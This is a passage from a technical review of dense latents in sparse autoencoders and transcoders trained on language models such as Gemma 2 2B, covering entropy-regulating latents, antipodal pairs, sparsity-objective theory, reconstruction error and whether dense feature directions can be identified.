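A test based on weights would be weak evidence in an earlier layer, where later computation could change or cancel the effect. After layer 25, only a final normalisation and the unembedding remain, so activity along these directions changes the scores of the listed tokens. It is less clear that the network represents letters as such. Tokens with similar spellings may have similar vectors in the unembedding matrix, so a direction that affects one would also affect the others.

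### Confidence in the prediction

Some directions in the residual stream have almost no direct effect on the logits because the unembedding matrix barely amplifies them. A singular value decomposition of the matrix ranks directions by how strongly it amplifies them. Sun and colleagues call a latent nullspace-aligned if more than 0.2 of the norm of its encoder direction lies in the span of the ten lowest-ranked directions. For a random direction in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional residual stream, this fraction would typically be about 0.07.

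At layer 25, 99.6% of latents fell below this cutoff. Of the few above it, 75% were dense, and these made up 40% of the layer's dense latents.

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) studies individual neurons in the final layer and explains why a network would write in directions that hardly affect its logits directly. Before the unembedding, the model normalises its state by dividing it by a measure of its size. Writing in these directions makes the state larger, so the division shrinks everything else, including the parts that determine the logits.

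Suppose that only two tokens are possible and their logits are 4 and 2. The model gives the first token a probability of 88%. If the extra component doubles the size of the state, the logits become 2 and 1, and the probability falls to 73%. The order of the tokens stays the same, but the model is less confident, so the entropy of its prediction (how spread out the probabilities are) rises. Since every prediction has some level of confidence, a signal that controls it would be relevant on every token.

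Sun and colleagues tested whether the dense latents work this way by replacing the activation's component along a latent's direction with a constant. For some nullspace latents, this changed the entropy much more than it did for 50 randomly chosen latents. The combined activity of one antipodal pair correlated strongly with the entropy, and ablating the pair lowered the entropy. This effect shrank substantially when they held the normalisation factor fixed, as expected if the pair acts through normalisation.

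This is the best-supported of the six classes, although some nullspace latents had a negligible effect on entropy. Sun and colleagues speculate that these may be involved in attention sinks, uninformative tokens (usually the first in the text) that receive a large share of the attention.

The same mechanism appears in models other than Gemma 2 2B. Stolfo and colleagues observed entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, LLaMA2 7B and the earlier Gemma 2B. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), ablating three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium lowered the entropy by more than 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. Ablating the same neurons in versions of the model without layer normalisation had almost no effect on the loss. These experiments concern neurons, so they don't show that SAEs for the other models would learn dense latents for the same signal.

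### The first principal component

SAEs might also learn dense latents simply because a few directions hold so much of the variance. *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents* reported in its abstract that dense latents align with the principal directions of variance, but Sun and colleagues later found this to be only partly true. One antipodal pair consistently reconstructs most of the first principal component, with a cosine similarity above 0.75. The other dense latents have little of their norm in that component, or even in the top five combined. At layer 12, changing the L0 or the dictionary size neither removed these latents nor added many more.

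The pair is hard to interpret from the text it fires on. Delisle and Tan explain that early MLP blocks write the extremely large values behind the dominant first component, and that these values create attention sinks. Attention heads can put their weight on a sink when no other token is relevant. This explains why the network needs the component, but not why a latent for it fires on most tokens. In the Llama models that Delisle and Tan studied, the latents that reconstruct the component fire almost exclusively at the first position, and so fire rarely.

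Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs on ten models. Their SAE for Gemma 2 2B also had two latents closely aligned with the first component, matching Sun and colleagues' result despite the different training method. Four of the other SAEs had one such latent, and five had none. Every SAE also had between 38 and 106 partially aligned latents, which jointly reconstructed the component in a way that varied with the random seed. A single matching pair is therefore not a general property of language models, or even of the Gemma 2 family.

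### From early to late layers

Dense latents in the early layers mostly depend on the current token and its position. The middle layers contain the ones that seem to follow the topic, and many in the final layers affect the prediction directly. The share of latents that are dense is stable from layer 5 to layer 23 and rises in the last two layers. In layers 0 to 4, the share jumps at some layers, mostly because of content-word latents just above the 10% cutoff. Sun and colleagues attribute these jumps, which don't appear at a cutoff of 20%, to variation in SAE training.

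They also measured the angles between the subspaces that dense latents span in different layers, using latents that fire on more than 20% of tokens. The angle is near 0° when two subspaces largely overlap and near 90° when they have little in common. Layers 0 to 4 share one subspace and layers 10 to 22 share another, while the last few layers differ from both. Subspaces spanned by 100 random non-dense latents had median angles near 90° for every pair of layers.

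The dense latents persist across layers 10 to 22, which suggests that the network maintains the same dense signals through much of its computation. Each layer's SAE is trained separately, so the overlap can't come from shared SAE weights. But the residual stream carries information forward unless a layer changes it, so some overlap would occur even if later layers didn't use that information.

### The densest latents in a transcoder

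Brian Chen and Josh Batson at Anthropic found partly similar results in a different kind of model, a 30-million-latent cross-layer transcoder trained on a Claude Haiku model. A cross-layer transcoder computes each latent from the activation at one layer, then uses a separate decoder for each target layer to add the latent's contribution to the MLP outputs at that layer and later ones (*CLT-Forge*, 2026).

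Many of the ten densest latents relate to tokenisation or grammar. The densest responds to content words, and others respond to line breaks, to commas, or to whether a sentence is likely to end. Chen and Batson describe their interpretations as best attempts, and found them plausible for six of the ten latents. The content-word latent resembles the early dense latents in Gemma 2 2B. The latents for sentence endings might be counterparts of Gemma's position latents, but they could instead be tracking punctuation.

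Chen and Batson joined each latent's decoder vectors for all the layers into one long vector, then compared these vectors between latents. The vectors for the content-word, line-break and comma latents had cosine similarities of about 0.5, so they pointed in somewhat similar directions.

A simple case shows why a transcoder's dense latents might not form the antipodal pairs seen in SAEs. Suppose an activation moves along a line between +3 and −3, and an MLP with one ReLU neuron takes this value as input. An SAE has to reproduce both +3 and −3, which takes an antipodal pair. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* notes that the pairs disappear when latents can take negative values. A transcoder has to reproduce the neuron's output, which is 3 for an input of +3 and 0 for an input of −3, and one latent is enough for that. With thousands of neurons, the two ends may produce quite different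 outputs, but there is no reason for these outputs to be exact opposites.

The comparison also involves two different language models, so the difference may not come from the training objective alone. Training an SAE and a transcoder on the same network would be a fairer test.

### The latents that remain unexplained

The six classes cover less than half of the dense latents in Gemma 2 2B. Coverage is probably better than average at layer 25, where the nullspace and alphabet classes together account for up to 60% of the dense latents. The taxonomy omits some possible classes. For example, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* mentions dense latents that fire on numeric data.

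The 2026 studies of position and principal components test parts of the account on other models, but no published study appears to have run all six tests on a language model other than Gemma 2 2B. Even for that model, the classification used only one dictionary size and one level of sparsity per layer.

Some of the unexplained latents may be noise, but others could be mixtures of signals that the tests would detect separately. The comparison of random seeds suggested that an SAE may find the dense subspace without finding the directions the network uses within it. For example, a direction halfway between the first principal component and a perpendicular direction has a cosine of 0.71 with that component, so it would fail the test for the principal-component class.

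A latent can also count as a position latent when position is only one of several signals it mixes. If its projection is an equal mix of n unrelated signals, its correlation with each is about 1/√n. With six signals this is 0.41, which is just enough to pass. Testing how well the whole dense subspace predicts position would avoid both errors, because the result wouldn't depend on which directions the SAE learned. But it wouldn't identify the direction that the network uses for position.

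## What does a sparsity constraint do to a feature that is usually on?

Some of the odd behaviour of dense latents follows from the training objective alone, whatever the feature represents. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) works out the optimal sparse code exactly for the simplest case, one feature on one line.

### One feature on one line

Dorrell used the L1 objective with nonnegative latents. The activation is a single number x, and the loss is the squared error plus 2λ times the sum of the latents' values. The feature counts as active whenever x is above its lowest value. If λ is small, a feature active less than half the time gets one latent, while a feature active more than half the time gets two, with opposite decoder directions.

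This happens because of the bias b. When λ is small, the SAE reconstructs x almost perfectly, so the latents have to supply the whole distance between b and x, and the penalty is proportional to the average distance. Raising b by a small amount increases the distance for every token below b and reduces it by the same amount for every token above b. The average distance therefore falls as b moves towards the side with more tokens, until b reaches the median, where each side has the same number of tokens.

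If x takes its lowest value on more than half of tokens, that value is the median. All other values lie above it, so one latent can represent them. Otherwise, x has values on both sides of the median, and the SAE needs an antipodal pair of latents, which point in opposite directions.

Suppose x is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. With the bias at the median, 3, one latent fires for 4 and 5 and the other for 1 and 2. Each fires 40% of the time, and the mean penalty is (2 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 2) / 5 = 1.2. With the bias at 1, a single latent is enough, but it fires 80% of the time and the mean penalty is (0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 5 = 2.0. The pair has a lower penalty even though it takes up two places in the dictionary, because the penalty depends only on the latents' values.

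This explains the antipodal pairs that Sun and colleagues measured. It also explains why no dense latent in their SAEs fires on more than half of tokens, since at most half of the values can lie on one side of a median.

It also makes the latents misleading. When x is 3, neither latent fires, although the feature is present at medium strength. The latent for low values fires most strongly when x is 1, where the feature is weakest. A researcher who looks at the texts that activate this latent most will see examples in which the feature is barely present.

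A larger λ also distorts the feature. Each latent's value falls by λ, and tokens whose feature value is within λ of the bias activate no latent. With λ = 0.5, the SAE in the example reconstructs the five values as 1.5, 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 4.5.

Two latents are always enough for one number, even when its distribution has an unusual cluster of very high values, which Dorrell had wondered might need a latent of its own. When Dorrell gave a code ten latents for one number and optimised it by gradient descent, only two were ever active. However, several latents with the same direction could reach exactly the same optimal loss if each were active on different tokens, so the objective doesn't rule out spreading one dense feature over many rarer latents.

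The theorem is about L1, while Sun and colleagues found their pairs in TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, which limit how many latents are active rather than how strongly they activate. In the example, both codes have an average of 0.8 active latents, so an L0 penalty would not favour either. For a bell-shaped feature, an L0 penalty would probably also lead to a pair, because the SAE can leave both latents off when x is close enough to the bias, and tokens are most common near the centre. This argument is separate from the theorem, and Dorrell lists the focus on an idealised objective, without specific encoders, as a limitation of the work.

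The pairs disappear under AbsoluteTopK, a rule that allows negative values and keeps the k latents furthest from zero. *AbsTopK* (2025) argues for such signed latents on the grounds that many properties have two opposite ends. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that they effectively double the dictionary's capacity without adding parameters. But a signed latent is denser than either member of the pair it replaces. In the example, it would have the same cost of 1.2 as the pair but fire on 80% of tokens.

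### Two dense features at once

Splitting a dense feature into a pair does little harm, because a researcher can recognise the two halves and recombine them. Two dense features in the same space cause a more serious problem.

Suppose two independent features have perpendicular directions, each is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, and the bias is 3 for both. With a pair of latents along each true direction, the mean L1 penalty is 1.2 per feature, or 2.4 in total. Rotating both pairs by 45 degrees puts each latent halfway between the true directions. The SAE can still reconstruct every activation perfectly, but the mean penalty for these wrong directions is lower, at about 2.26.

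When features are rare, the true directions have a lower L1 penalty than the diagonal ones. If each feature is 0 on 90% of tokens and either 1 or −1 on the rest, the average penalty is 0.20 for the true directions and about 0.27 for the diagonal ones.

Both features differ from the bias on the same token much more often in the dense case (64% of tokens) than in the rare case (1%). When both features are 2 above the bias, for example, the true latents' values add up to 4, while one diagonal latent can represent the same point with a value of 2.83. If the feature values follow a bell curve with the same spread in both directions, every rotation of the latents gives the same average total value. This would explain why SAEs trained with different random seeds find the same dense subspace but different directions inside it.

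This failure comes from density. The two features are uncorrelated, and the dictionary has enough latents to represent both exactly.

More latents don't solve the problem. In several dimensions, the best bias for small λ is the geometric median, the point with the smallest average distance to the activations. Dorrell shows that an unlimited dictionary would then have one latent for every ray from this point that contains data. If an activation lies 3 units from the bias along one feature and 4 along another, the sparsity penalty is 7 with two latents but 5 with a single latent aimed at the activation. When Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on points arranged in a cross, only four became active, one for each arm. But two independent dense features fill an area, which has rays in every direction, so an unlimited dictionary would have a latent for every direction.

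Dorrell also derived a condition that any two latents must meet at an optimum of the L1 objective. One minus the cosine between their decoder directions must lie between the smallest and largest values that latent 1 takes on tokens where latent 2 is off, each divided by latent 1's overall mean. Two rare latents easily meet this condition, because latent 1 ranges from zero to many times its mean on those tokens. If the two latents are never off together, the smallest ratio is above zero, which limits how closely their directions can align. For example, a smallest ratio of 0.4 rules out any cosine above 0.6.

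Dorrell tested this on an L1 SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2. On text like the training data, none of about 14 million pairs of latents broke the condition. The theory therefore seems to describe at least one real SAE. But the test does not show that the SAE's latents match features, because any optimal latent must meet the condition, and the diagonal latents in the example are optimal without matching features.

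### Variation spread over many directions

A sparse code can also lose a dense component altogether. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, give a simple model of how this happens. They write an activation as

h = a v₁ + b g

The vector v₁ is a direction that is always present at the same strength a. It could represent a word that tends to appear whenever a model reasons step by step. The vector g represents everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next. It is normally distributed, with equal variance along each of k − 1 other perpendicular directions, and is scaled so that its average squared length is 1 for any k.

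Ma and colleagues give the SAE a perfect dictionary, with one latent for each of the k directions, and allow its latents to be negative. Anything lost in the code is therefore due to the sparsity rule.

With an L1 penalty of λ times the sum of the latents' absolute values, every coordinate moves λ/2 towards zero, and any coordinate smaller than that becomes zero. The stable direction keeps a strength of a − λ/2. The average squared length that survives from the spread-out part is at most

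b² × √(2/π) × e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

The share of the spread-out part's squared length that survives falls exponentially as the number of directions grows. For a = b = 1 and λ = 0.4, the stable direction keeps a strength of 0.8. If the spread-out part occupies 4 directions, about half of its squared length survives. If the same total squared length is spread over 100 directions, only about 1% survives, because each coordinate is typically around 0.1, below the threshold of 0.2.

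TopK does not shrink the values it keeps, but it keeps only K of them. Ma and colleagues show that the share of the spread-out part that survives is on average at most

K / (k − 1) × (2 ln(2(k − 1)) + 2)

With K = 10 and 1,000 directions, this is 17%. With K = 64, the formula gives more than 100%, so it is uninformative for a typical SAE unless the variation covers several thousand directions.

The effect of the L1 penalty depends on both dimension and density. If one of the 100 coordinates in the L1 example kept its average square of 0.01 but was active on only 1% of tokens, its value on those tokens would be 1, and the code would keep 0.8 of it. The penalty removes the dense version because its activity is spread thinly over all tokens.

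The result matters less for a small dense subspace with strong variation. Ten dense directions need about ten active latents per token, which a TopK SAE with K = 64 can provide. This is consistent with SAEs learning dense latents. The features most at risk are weak ones and those that need many dimensions.

In *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) show the effect of dimension more directly by training SAEs on artificial clusters of points with different numbers of dimensions. TopK had high reconstruction error on clusters with more than K dimensions, while ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs could, at least to some extent, adjust the number of active latents to the cluster. Even a cluster that is rare in the data can have more than K dimensions, so density isn't the cause of the error.

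Ma and colleagues use their model to motivate experiments on latents that seem to detect reasoning. In 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, between 45% and 90% of the candidate latents fired after the researchers inserted a few associated words into text that contained no reasoning. This fits the prediction that SAEs retain the stable cue, but the experiments don't measure how much of the remaining variation SAEs lose. Ma and colleagues also don't rule out that information about reasoning is spread over many latents.

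### Spanning a continuous structure or tiling it

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) study how SAEs represent properties that vary continuously, such as temperature or the year of an event. They found that in Llama 3.1 8B, activations for such a property tend to lie on a manifold, a curved line or surface with few dimensions. The network seems to use these structures, because its predictions changed smoothly when the researchers moved an activation along the curve from one weekday to the next.

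A dictionary can represent a manifold in two ways. In what the paper calls capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the subspace that contains the manifold. The same latents are active at every point, and their values work like coordinates. In tiling, different latents cover different regions of the manifold. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary by Goodfire, the interpretability company where much of the work was done, gives the example of temperature, where one latent fires for cold weather and another for extreme heat.

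Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two forms of tiling. They call a manifold shattered if its regions share almost no latents, and diluted if its regions share many latents but no small group of latents is enough for the whole manifold.

An antipodal pair is the smallest case of tiling, with one latent for each half of a line. Spanning a higher-dimensional space also takes more latents when they are non-negative. Two can reach only the wedge between their directions, so reaching every point of a plane takes at least three.

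The researchers first built artificial data from 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres and spirals, in a 128-dimensional space. They trained TopK SAEs with different values of k and measured how well a small group of latents could reconstruct each manifold, limiting the group's size based on the number of dimensions the manifold needs. These groups reconstructed the manifolds best when k was about 4. At lower values, the manifolds were split across unrelated groups of latents, and at higher values they were diluted.

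They then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with an L0 of 64, 128 or 256, and analysed only those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each manifold, they added latents one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The explained variance kept rising even when there were many more latents than the manifold has dimensions. The SAEs had therefore not represented the manifold with a compact group of latents, and they classify this result as dilution.

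Individual latents showed the same pattern. Along the manifold for years, some latents fired at every tenth year, following the last digit, while others carried information about the decade. Each latent fired over a limited range, and the ranges overlapped.

Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that an SAE has represented a structure in a usable form. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that some of the differences between training runs arise because one manifold can have many equally good tilings.

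These failures come mainly from dimension and curvature rather than density, because most tokens have nothing to do with years or temperatures. But tiling could also cause a count of dense latents to miss a dense feature. If a feature is present on 80% of tokens and ten latents split those tokens evenly, each latent fires on only 8% of tokens.

To find groups of related latents, Bhalla and colleagues fitted an Ising model, a tool from physics, to data on which latents are on for each token. The model gives every pair of latents a coupling that allows for the effects of the other latents. The coupling is positive if the pair tend to fire together and negative if they exclude each other. Capture should give mostly positive couplings, shattering strongly negative ones and dilution a mixture. In one BatchTopK SAE, the method recovered the groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It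 also found a group that the researchers had not looked for, which tracks the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements.

The method is less suited to dense features. A separate term in the model accounts for how often each latent fires, so latents that are active on nearly every token have weak couplings. If such latents together spanned a dense subspace, the method would probably fail to detect them.

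### When L0 is too low or too high

An SAE can learn dense features without error when each is active less than half of the time. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built artificial activations from five perpendicular features, each active 40% of the time, which counts as dense by the usual threshold. An average of two features were active at once, and a BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five perfectly. Because these features are off more than half of the time, they fall on the side of Dorrell's threshold where a feature gets one latent.

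The recovery failed when the L0 was slightly too low. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made one feature positively correlated with the other four and reduced the L0 to 1.8. They initialized this SAE at the correct solution, so any error had to come from training. The latents for the other four features each took on a positive component of the correlated feature, or a negative component when the correlation was negative.

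Mixing features in one latent can reduce the reconstruction error. Suppose features A and B are perpendicular and have strength 1, B is present on half of the tokens where A is present, and the SAE can use only one latent for these tokens. If the latent points exactly along A, the squared error is 1 whenever B is present and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.5. If the latent represents A plus half of B, the error is 0.25 on every token, but the latent no longer matches either feature.

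Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same effect in a larger set of 50 correlated features, of which 11 were active on average. With an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the true features and the same L0 had an error of 4.88. The latents for the most frequent features were affected most. The researchers also proved that when L0 is too low, the true dictionary is not a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from it.

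An L0 that is too high also produces mixed latents, but this is easier to undo. An SAE whose L0 started too high and was lowered to the correct value during training still learned the right features, while one whose L0 started too low did not fully recover.

In real models, nobody knows the correct L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B and found that probes on small sets of latents worked best at an L0 of about 200. The average similarity between decoder directions, which was lowest at the correct L0 in the artificial data, rose sharply when L0 fell below roughly the same value. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. The estimate of 200 is rough because for Gemma the similarity stayed low over a wide range of L0. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to fire too often and others too rarely, so perhaps no single L0 suits the whole dictionary.

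The mixing happens when features are correlated and the L0 is too low. Dense features make it worse indirectly, by using up active latents. In an SAE with an L0 of 50, 20 dense one-dimensional features can take up to 20 active latents on every token, leaving only about 30 for everything else. An L0 that would be enough for the sparse features alone can therefore be too low when there are dense features as well.

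### What is left in the reconstruction error

Any part of the activation that SAEs fail to represent should remain in the reconstruction error. Gao and colleagues noticed that this error approaches a constant above zero as dictionaries grow, and speculated that activations contain a component with denser structure.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much of an autoencoder's error is a linear function of the activation. They collected about 247,000 activations each from Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and computed the error x − x̂ for each activation x and its reconstruction x̂. They then fitted a linear map from x to the error on 150,000 of the activations and tested it on the rest.

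The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE, and typically about half. It explained less for wider SAEs and for those with a higher L0. The squared length of the error was easier to predict, with a linear probe usually explaining between 70% and 95% of its variance.

An omitted subspace would explain this result. If an SAE reconstructed everything except a subspace with orthonormal basis U, its error would be UUᵀx, which a linear map can predict perfectly from x. Engels and colleagues conclude that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large linear subspaces.

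The SAEs' reconstructions were about 10% too short, which is a simpler explanation for the predicted error but can't account for all of it. If shrinkage were the only cause, the predicted error would be a fixed fraction of x, but its cosine similarity with x was only about 0.5.

Engels and colleagues divide the error into three parts:

error = Dense(x) + Introduced(x) + features not yet learned

Dense(x) is the part of the activation that is not a sparse sum of directions. Introduced(x) is the error the SAE adds by getting its learned features slightly wrong. The researchers suspect that the linearly predictable part of the SAE's error is mostly Dense(x) and missing features, while the rest is mostly Introduced(x).

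They checked this on artificial activations, made by adding known amounts of random noise to an SAE's output. Their estimate of Dense(x) correlated at 0.98 with the noise added to the activation, and their estimate of Introduced(x) at 0.90 with the noise added to the reconstruction. The check worked less well when they built the activations from random directions, so it depends on the artificial data resembling real activations.

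In the middle layers of the Gemma models, the error that a linear map can predict shrank as dictionaries grew at a fixed L0, while the rest of the error stayed roughly constant. We would expect this if larger SAEs learn features that smaller ones miss. But when the researchers extrapolated the trend, some linear error remained even for very wide SAEs, and this remainder is their best candidate for a dense component. Both kinds of error raised the language model's loss roughly in proportion to their size, so both affect the model's predictions.

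A better encoder does not remove the problem. Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary fixed and used a slower search to choose the latents for each activation. This reduced the total error by only 3% to 5% and left the non-linear part of the error almost unchanged.

We can't tell whether an error comes from density by predicting it linearly from x, because a missing rare feature also leaves an error that is linear in x if its direction is distinct enough from the others. Engels and colleagues define Dense(x) as something that does not fit in a low-dimensional linear subspace, which could be noise or a feature with no fixed direction. The dense latents in Gemma 2 2B are different because they span a small subspace that the SAE has at least partly learned.

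Even so, Engels and colleagues suggest adding a low-rank dense path to the SAE for subspaces that are hard to encode sparsely. The path alone would not stop the sparse dictionary from encoding the same component again. It could help the SAE reconstruct the missing subspace, but a lower error would not show that the directions were right, since the rotated latents in the earlier example also gave a perfect reconstruction.

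## What would count as recovering a dense feature?

In the earlier example with two dense features, the L1 penalty favoured the wrong axes, but the true directions could still be identified from the activations because features with the values 1 to 5 place the points on a square grid whose sides run along those directions. Other dense features produce no such pattern, and then no method that uses only activations can find their directions.

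### Rotating two normal features

Suppose the strengths of two features, u₁ and u₂, are independent standard normal variables. Each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and knowing one says nothing about the other. The network stores them along perpendicular directions a₁ and a₂, so the activation is u₁a₁ + u₂a₂. Now define

v₁ = (u₁ + u₂) / √2

v₂ = (u₁ − u₂) / √2

Both have mean 0 and variance (1 + 1) / 2 = 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1) / 2 = 0, which for jointly normal variables means that they are independent. So v₁ and v₂ are independent standard normal variables too, and they describe the same activation:

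u₁a₁ + u₂a₂ = v₁ (a₁ + a₂)/√2 + v₂ (a₁ − a₂)/√2

Even with unlimited data, we can't determine from the activations alone whether the network uses a₁ and a₂ or the two diagonals. The joint density of u₁ and u₂ is proportional to exp(−(u₁² + u₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin, so a plot of the activations is a round cloud with no preferred axes.

The same holds for r features and any rotation. Write the activation as x = Au, where the columns of A are the feature directions. For any rotation matrix Q,

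x = Au = (AQᵀ)(Qu)

and Qu is again a vector of independent standard normal variables. It takes r(r − 1)/2 angles to specify a rotation in r dimensions, so the data leave one angle undetermined for two features and 45 for ten.

Principal component analysis returns definite axes when the variances differ, but these axes match the network's features only if the features are perpendicular. We can't tell from the activations whether they are, because a normal distribution is fully determined by its mean and covariance, and many sets of directions that are not perpendicular produce the same covariance.

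Reconstruction loss can also stay the same under rotation when the data are not normal. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) consider a linear autoencoder with an orthonormal decoder W, which reconstructs x as WWᵀx. Replacing W with WQ, where Q is a rotation, leaves the reconstruction unchanged because WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ. Such an autoencoder can find the subspace with the most variance, but its loss is the same for every set of orthonormal axes within that subspace.

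The obstacle in the first argument is that the feature is normally distributed, not that it is dense. A feature that is always present but not normally distributed can still leave a visible axis, and methods based on statistical independence use this. But a direction in a real network also picks up interference from many other features, and sums of many small independent contributions tend towards a normal distribution. A dense feature may therefore look more normal in the activations than it is.

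### Why sparse features have visible axes

Suppose instead that each of the two features is on with probability p, independently of the other, and otherwise exactly zero. Among the tokens where at least one feature is on, the share where only one is on is

2(1 − p) / (2 − p)

Each of these tokens lies exactly on a true axis. Their share is 99.5% for features that are on 1% of the time, so the plot looks like a cross. It falls to 67% at a density of 50%, to 18% at 90%, and to zero for features that are always on. Representing a token on an arm of the cross would take two active latents if the latents were rotated, but takes only one with the true latents. This is why the sparsity assumption could determine the axes.

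Peng, Kleinberg and Garg prove a general version in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026). They assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most K out of M feature directions, that the directions are distinct enough for each activation to have only one sparse code, and that every set of K features occurs together at sufficiently varied strengths. Under these assumptions, any exact dictionary with the same M and K must contain the same directions, though possibly in a different order. Every exact dictionary needs at least K directions for some activations, and one with fewer than M directions in total needs at least 2K for some activations.

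A feature that is always on breaks the last assumption, because sets of K features that leave it out never occur. A feature that is on for 90% of inputs does not necessarily break it, so in theory the problem arises only at 100%. In practice it probably arises below 100%, because noise would make it hard to tell the few tokens that lie on an axis from the many that lie near it.

Other results of this kind assume limits on how often features occur together. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs (2025)* assumes low co-occurrence and notes that isolating individual features may be impossible otherwise. Two independent features that are each on for 80% of tokens occur together on 64%. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* proves that the dictionaries of two trained SAEs must nearly agree under certain conditions, but it too assumes sparse codes and sufficiently varied activations.

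Even the directions of sparse features can be hard to identify from the data if there are enough features. Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, point out that sums of sparse features become approximately normal when the features greatly outnumber the dimensions. On artificial data, their best estimates of the number of active features were accurate only up to about 20. They also found that the token embeddings of several language models were much sparser than normally distributed data. This finding is about the activations as a whole, so a small dense subspace within them could still be close to normal.

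### Span, directions and function

A claim to have recovered dense features can mean three things. A method recovers the span if its latents span the same subspace as the features. It recovers the directions if each feature has a latent that points along it. It recovers the function if it shows how the network uses the features, such as which later components read them and how they change the output.

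Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their dense latents may meet the first standard but not the second, so their evidence from retraining and random seeds concerns only the subspace that the latents span.

An autoencoder can meet one standard for recovery and fail another, as a small example shows. The two normal features are again stored along a₁ = (1, 0, 0) and a₂ = (0, 1, 0) in a three-dimensional activation space. An autoencoder learns the diagonals d₁ = (0.71, 0.71, 0) and d₂ = (0.71, −0.71, 0), and its latents can be negative. A later layer of the network uses only u₁.

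| Measure | True directions | Diagonals |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 100% | 100% |
| Largest angle between the learned and true planes | 0° | 0° |
| Mean cosine with the matching true direction | 1 | 0.71 |
| Variance in u₁ that a probe on both latents explains | 100% | 100% |
| Variance in u₁ that a probe on the best single latent explains | 100% | 50% |
| Mean squared error in the later layer's input after ablating each latent in turn | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

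Measures that depend only on the plane can't distinguish the diagonals from the true directions, but the last row shows how the network's own computation can. Ablating d₁ leaves the activation ((u₁ − u₂)/2, (u₂ − u₁)/2, 0), so the later layer receives (u₁ − u₂)/2 instead of u₁. Ablating d₂ does equal damage. A researcher who tested only the diagonals would conclude that the network uses both latents equally. With the true directions, one ablation removes everything the layer uses and the other has no effect.

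This works because the later layer treats the two directions differently. If it used only the overall size √(u₁² + u₂²), every pair of perpendicular axes would give the same ablation results. No pair would then be the correct one, so failing to recover individual directions would not be a shortcoming, and a full account of the function would describe the plane as a single two-dimensional feature.

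### Measures for each standard

Principal angles are suitable for comparing the learned subspace with the true one. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between directions perpendicular to those already used. If the columns of U and V form orthonormal bases of the two subspaces, the cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of UᵀV. If the autoencoder above had learned the plane spanned by (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.94, 0.34), the angles would be 0° and 20°.

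The largest angle is the one to check because it is 90° whenever a method misses a direction entirely. The median angle can still be small in that case, and variance explained can still be high, as the earlier results on dominant principal components showed.

For individual directions, the natural measure is the cosine between each learned direction and its feature. The diagonals' score of 0.71 is the lowest that any perpendicular pair in the correct plane can get, because rotating the pair further brings each latent closer to the other feature. The score therefore doesn't show partial recovery of the individual directions. A fair baseline is a random rotation inside the recovered subspace. Comparing with random directions in the whole activation space would make a method seem to have found the individual directions when it had found only their span.

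Nobody knows the true directions in a real language model, so researchers instead check whether different training runs find the same directions. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence that the directions are right than disagreement is that they are wrong, because a method's built-in bias can make it pick the same wrong axes every time. Principal component analysis, for example, always returns the same axes for the same data, whether or not they are the true directions.

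Changing the data is a harder test. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs on activations from two text-embedding models, using five different collections of text. Between 26% and 59% of the learned directions matched across pairs of collections, compared with mostly 0% and at most 15% of principal components. The principal components depended heavily on the choice of text, as one would expect if they were not the model's features. But the SAEs' advantage mainly concerns sparse features, and the comparison doesn't test dense ones separately.

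A linear probe on all the latents tests their span, since its weights can adjust to give the same predictions after any rotation of the latents. A probe on one latent can lose accuracy after a rotation, so it tests that latent's direction.

Gupte and colleagues observed this pattern in a real model. They repeatedly trained the small language model Pythia-160M on its own output and fine-tuned an SAE after each of five rounds. They compared the results with those from a copy trained on real text. Fine-tuning largely restored the SAE's reconstruction and the accuracy of probes that used all its latents, but probes that used only the top few latents stayed worse. In Gemma 2 2B, the results varied between layers. The rotation argument explains how the two kinds of probe can differ in accuracy, but it doesn't prove that a rotation happened in Pythia.

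Function calls for causal tests, and these are the least reliable measures so far. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six measures from SAEBench, a widely used set of SAE tests. Two of them rely on ablation:

- Targeted Probe Perturbation trains a probe for each of several classes, such as professions. It zeroes the latents that matter most to one probe and compares the damage to that probe with the damage to the others.
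- Spurious Correlation Removal trains a probe on biased data, for instance data in which every doctor is male. It zeroes the latents most associated with the irrelevant attribute and measures how much of the bias disappears.

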